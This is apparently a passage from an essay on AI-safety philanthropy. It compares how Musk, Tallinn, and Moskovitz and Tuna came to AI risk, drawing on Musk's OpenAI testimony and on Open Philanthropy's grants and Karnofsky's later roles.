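Musk paid in quarterly donations and also covered the rent on an office building, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). The total was far smaller than the public had heard. OpenAI had spoken of as much as $1 billion at its launch, and Musk wrote in 2023 that he had donated $100 million. In court, he gave a total below both figures after the judge told him to answer, and said that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas.

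Musk told the jury that he wanted a nonprofit because he was worried about safety and didn't want companies like Google to have sole control of AI. But in 2017 he and his co-founders discussed adding a for-profit arm. The plan collapsed, he left the board in 2018, and in 2023 he started xAI, an OpenAI competitor.

The hypothesis that the route shaped later funding partly fits Musk. Twice he distrusted the people leading AI and helped start a rival. But he had said that the danger was greatest when a closed, for-profit company controlled AI, and xAI was set up to make a profit. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether that carried a safety risk, Musk agreed that it did. His fear could explain why he wanted another lab in 2015, but it doesn't explain why he made xAI a for-profit company.

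It also doesn't explain the FLI gift. Musk already distrusted Google when he made the gift, yet the money went to academics who would publish their results for anyone to use, including Google. He funded a research programme when somebody brought him one, and a laboratory when he had the chance to help found it.

It is unclear whether he funded any other AI safety research after 2015. Bloomberg's and Ortutay's accounts of his testimony mention none, but the case concerned OpenAI, so the lawyers had little reason to ask about his other gifts.

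### A programme that outlasted its founder

In 2017 Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board the same year. Two funders had now funded the same laboratory within two years of its founding, though one had come to AI risk through quarrels with a friend and the other through a list of criteria.

Musk and Karnofsky differed more in what they wanted from OpenAI than in where the money went. Musk sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats. Karnofsky had one seat, which let him question staff and vote on decisions but not run OpenAI. That role suits a grantmaking organisation, although Musk's habit of running the companies he backs could explain the contrast on its own, whatever their views on AI.

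Open Philanthropy made its later AI grants alongside grants for its other causes. One list of its grants includes $863,143 for a Princeton project to measure how well AI can do AI research, $5.3 million for the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to animal products, and $200,000 for a scheme to turn countries' debt repayments into health spending.

The Princeton project bears on how much one improvement in AI helps with the next, a question Yudkowsky and Hanson couldn't settle. Its leader, Arvind Narayanan, is a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, so a funder who only wanted to support allies would have had little reason to fund the project. The grant is in keeping with the rigorous assessment Berger wanted in 2014.

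Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 but kept his board seat for the time being. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024) that he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to avoid confusion about his role, partly because of his marriage to Anthropic's president. For more than a year, he had been working on early-warning tests for dangerous AI, tied to promises to stop development if protections weren't ready.

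The programme carried on without him, and in the spring of 2026, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it was recruiting for several AI grantmaking jobs. This is the best evidence that Moskovitz and Tuna's route produced an institution, since the work continued after the man who had done most to bring them to AI risk left. But the institution still relies mostly on the couple's money, so it would probably have more trouble surviving if they lost interest.

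Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. He told 80,000 Hours that a company at the frontier can reduce risk in ways that outsiders can't, for example by developing safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna had already invested in Anthropic, and Musk had started two AI laboratories. Funders from all three routes put money into companies that build advanced AI, so differences between the routes can't explain why they did.

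### What else differed

The funders also differed in several ways that have nothing to do with who persuaded them.

| | Tallinn | Musk | Moskovitz and Tuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main route | Essays | Conversations, then a book | A method and an adviser |
| First AI risk gift | About 2009 | 2015 | 2015 |
| Earlier work | Programming | Running several companies | Running a company; journalism |
| Who chooses recipients now | A panel that he weights | Musk, as far as is known | Professional staff |

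Any one row of the table could explain much of the later spending. When Tallinn started giving, there were hardly any groups to fund besides the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford, so a donor of almost any temperament would have ended up close to Yudkowsky's circle. By the time Open Philanthropy arrived, nearly 300 teams had applied to FLI's competition.

Wealth also limited what each funder could pay for. In 2024 Tallinn gave away roughly a tenth of his fortune, as estimated by Äripäev. He could support dozens of small groups or buy a share of a company that other people ran, but he couldn't have paid for a laboratory to rival Google's, whereas Musk had enough money to at least start one.

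Temperament probably matters most in Musk's case. He had built a rocket company because he thought humanity needed a refuge, and had started a car company when few others made electric cars. Even if he had come to AI risk by reading a thousand essays on his phone, he might have started a laboratory. Tallinn told Hsu that he sees himself as somebody who catalyses good projects, which fits with his turning down a seat on Anthropic's board.

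Three cases can't separate these explanations. If chance alone paired three routes with three styles of giving, there would be six possible pairings, so even a prediction written down in advance would be right one time in six. This one came from looking at what the funders had already done, which makes a good fit even less surprising.

Changes within a single funder's giving are more informative, because the route stays the same while the money, the staff and the state of AI all change. Tallinn went from funding one institute to nearly 90 recommendations, and from relying on his own judgement to using a panel with its own software. Those changes fit the growth of his fortune and of the field, while his choice of whose judgement to trust changed least.

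Thiel's giving offers some support for that narrower idea, because he had bet on the institute's people and lost interest around the time they disappointed him. Tallinn checked the argument first, and he kept giving even as his view of the danger changed. If he had come to AI risk through GiveWell in 2015, he might still have needed a panel to give away $34 million ten years later, but he would have been less likely to put the two heads of MIRI on that panel.
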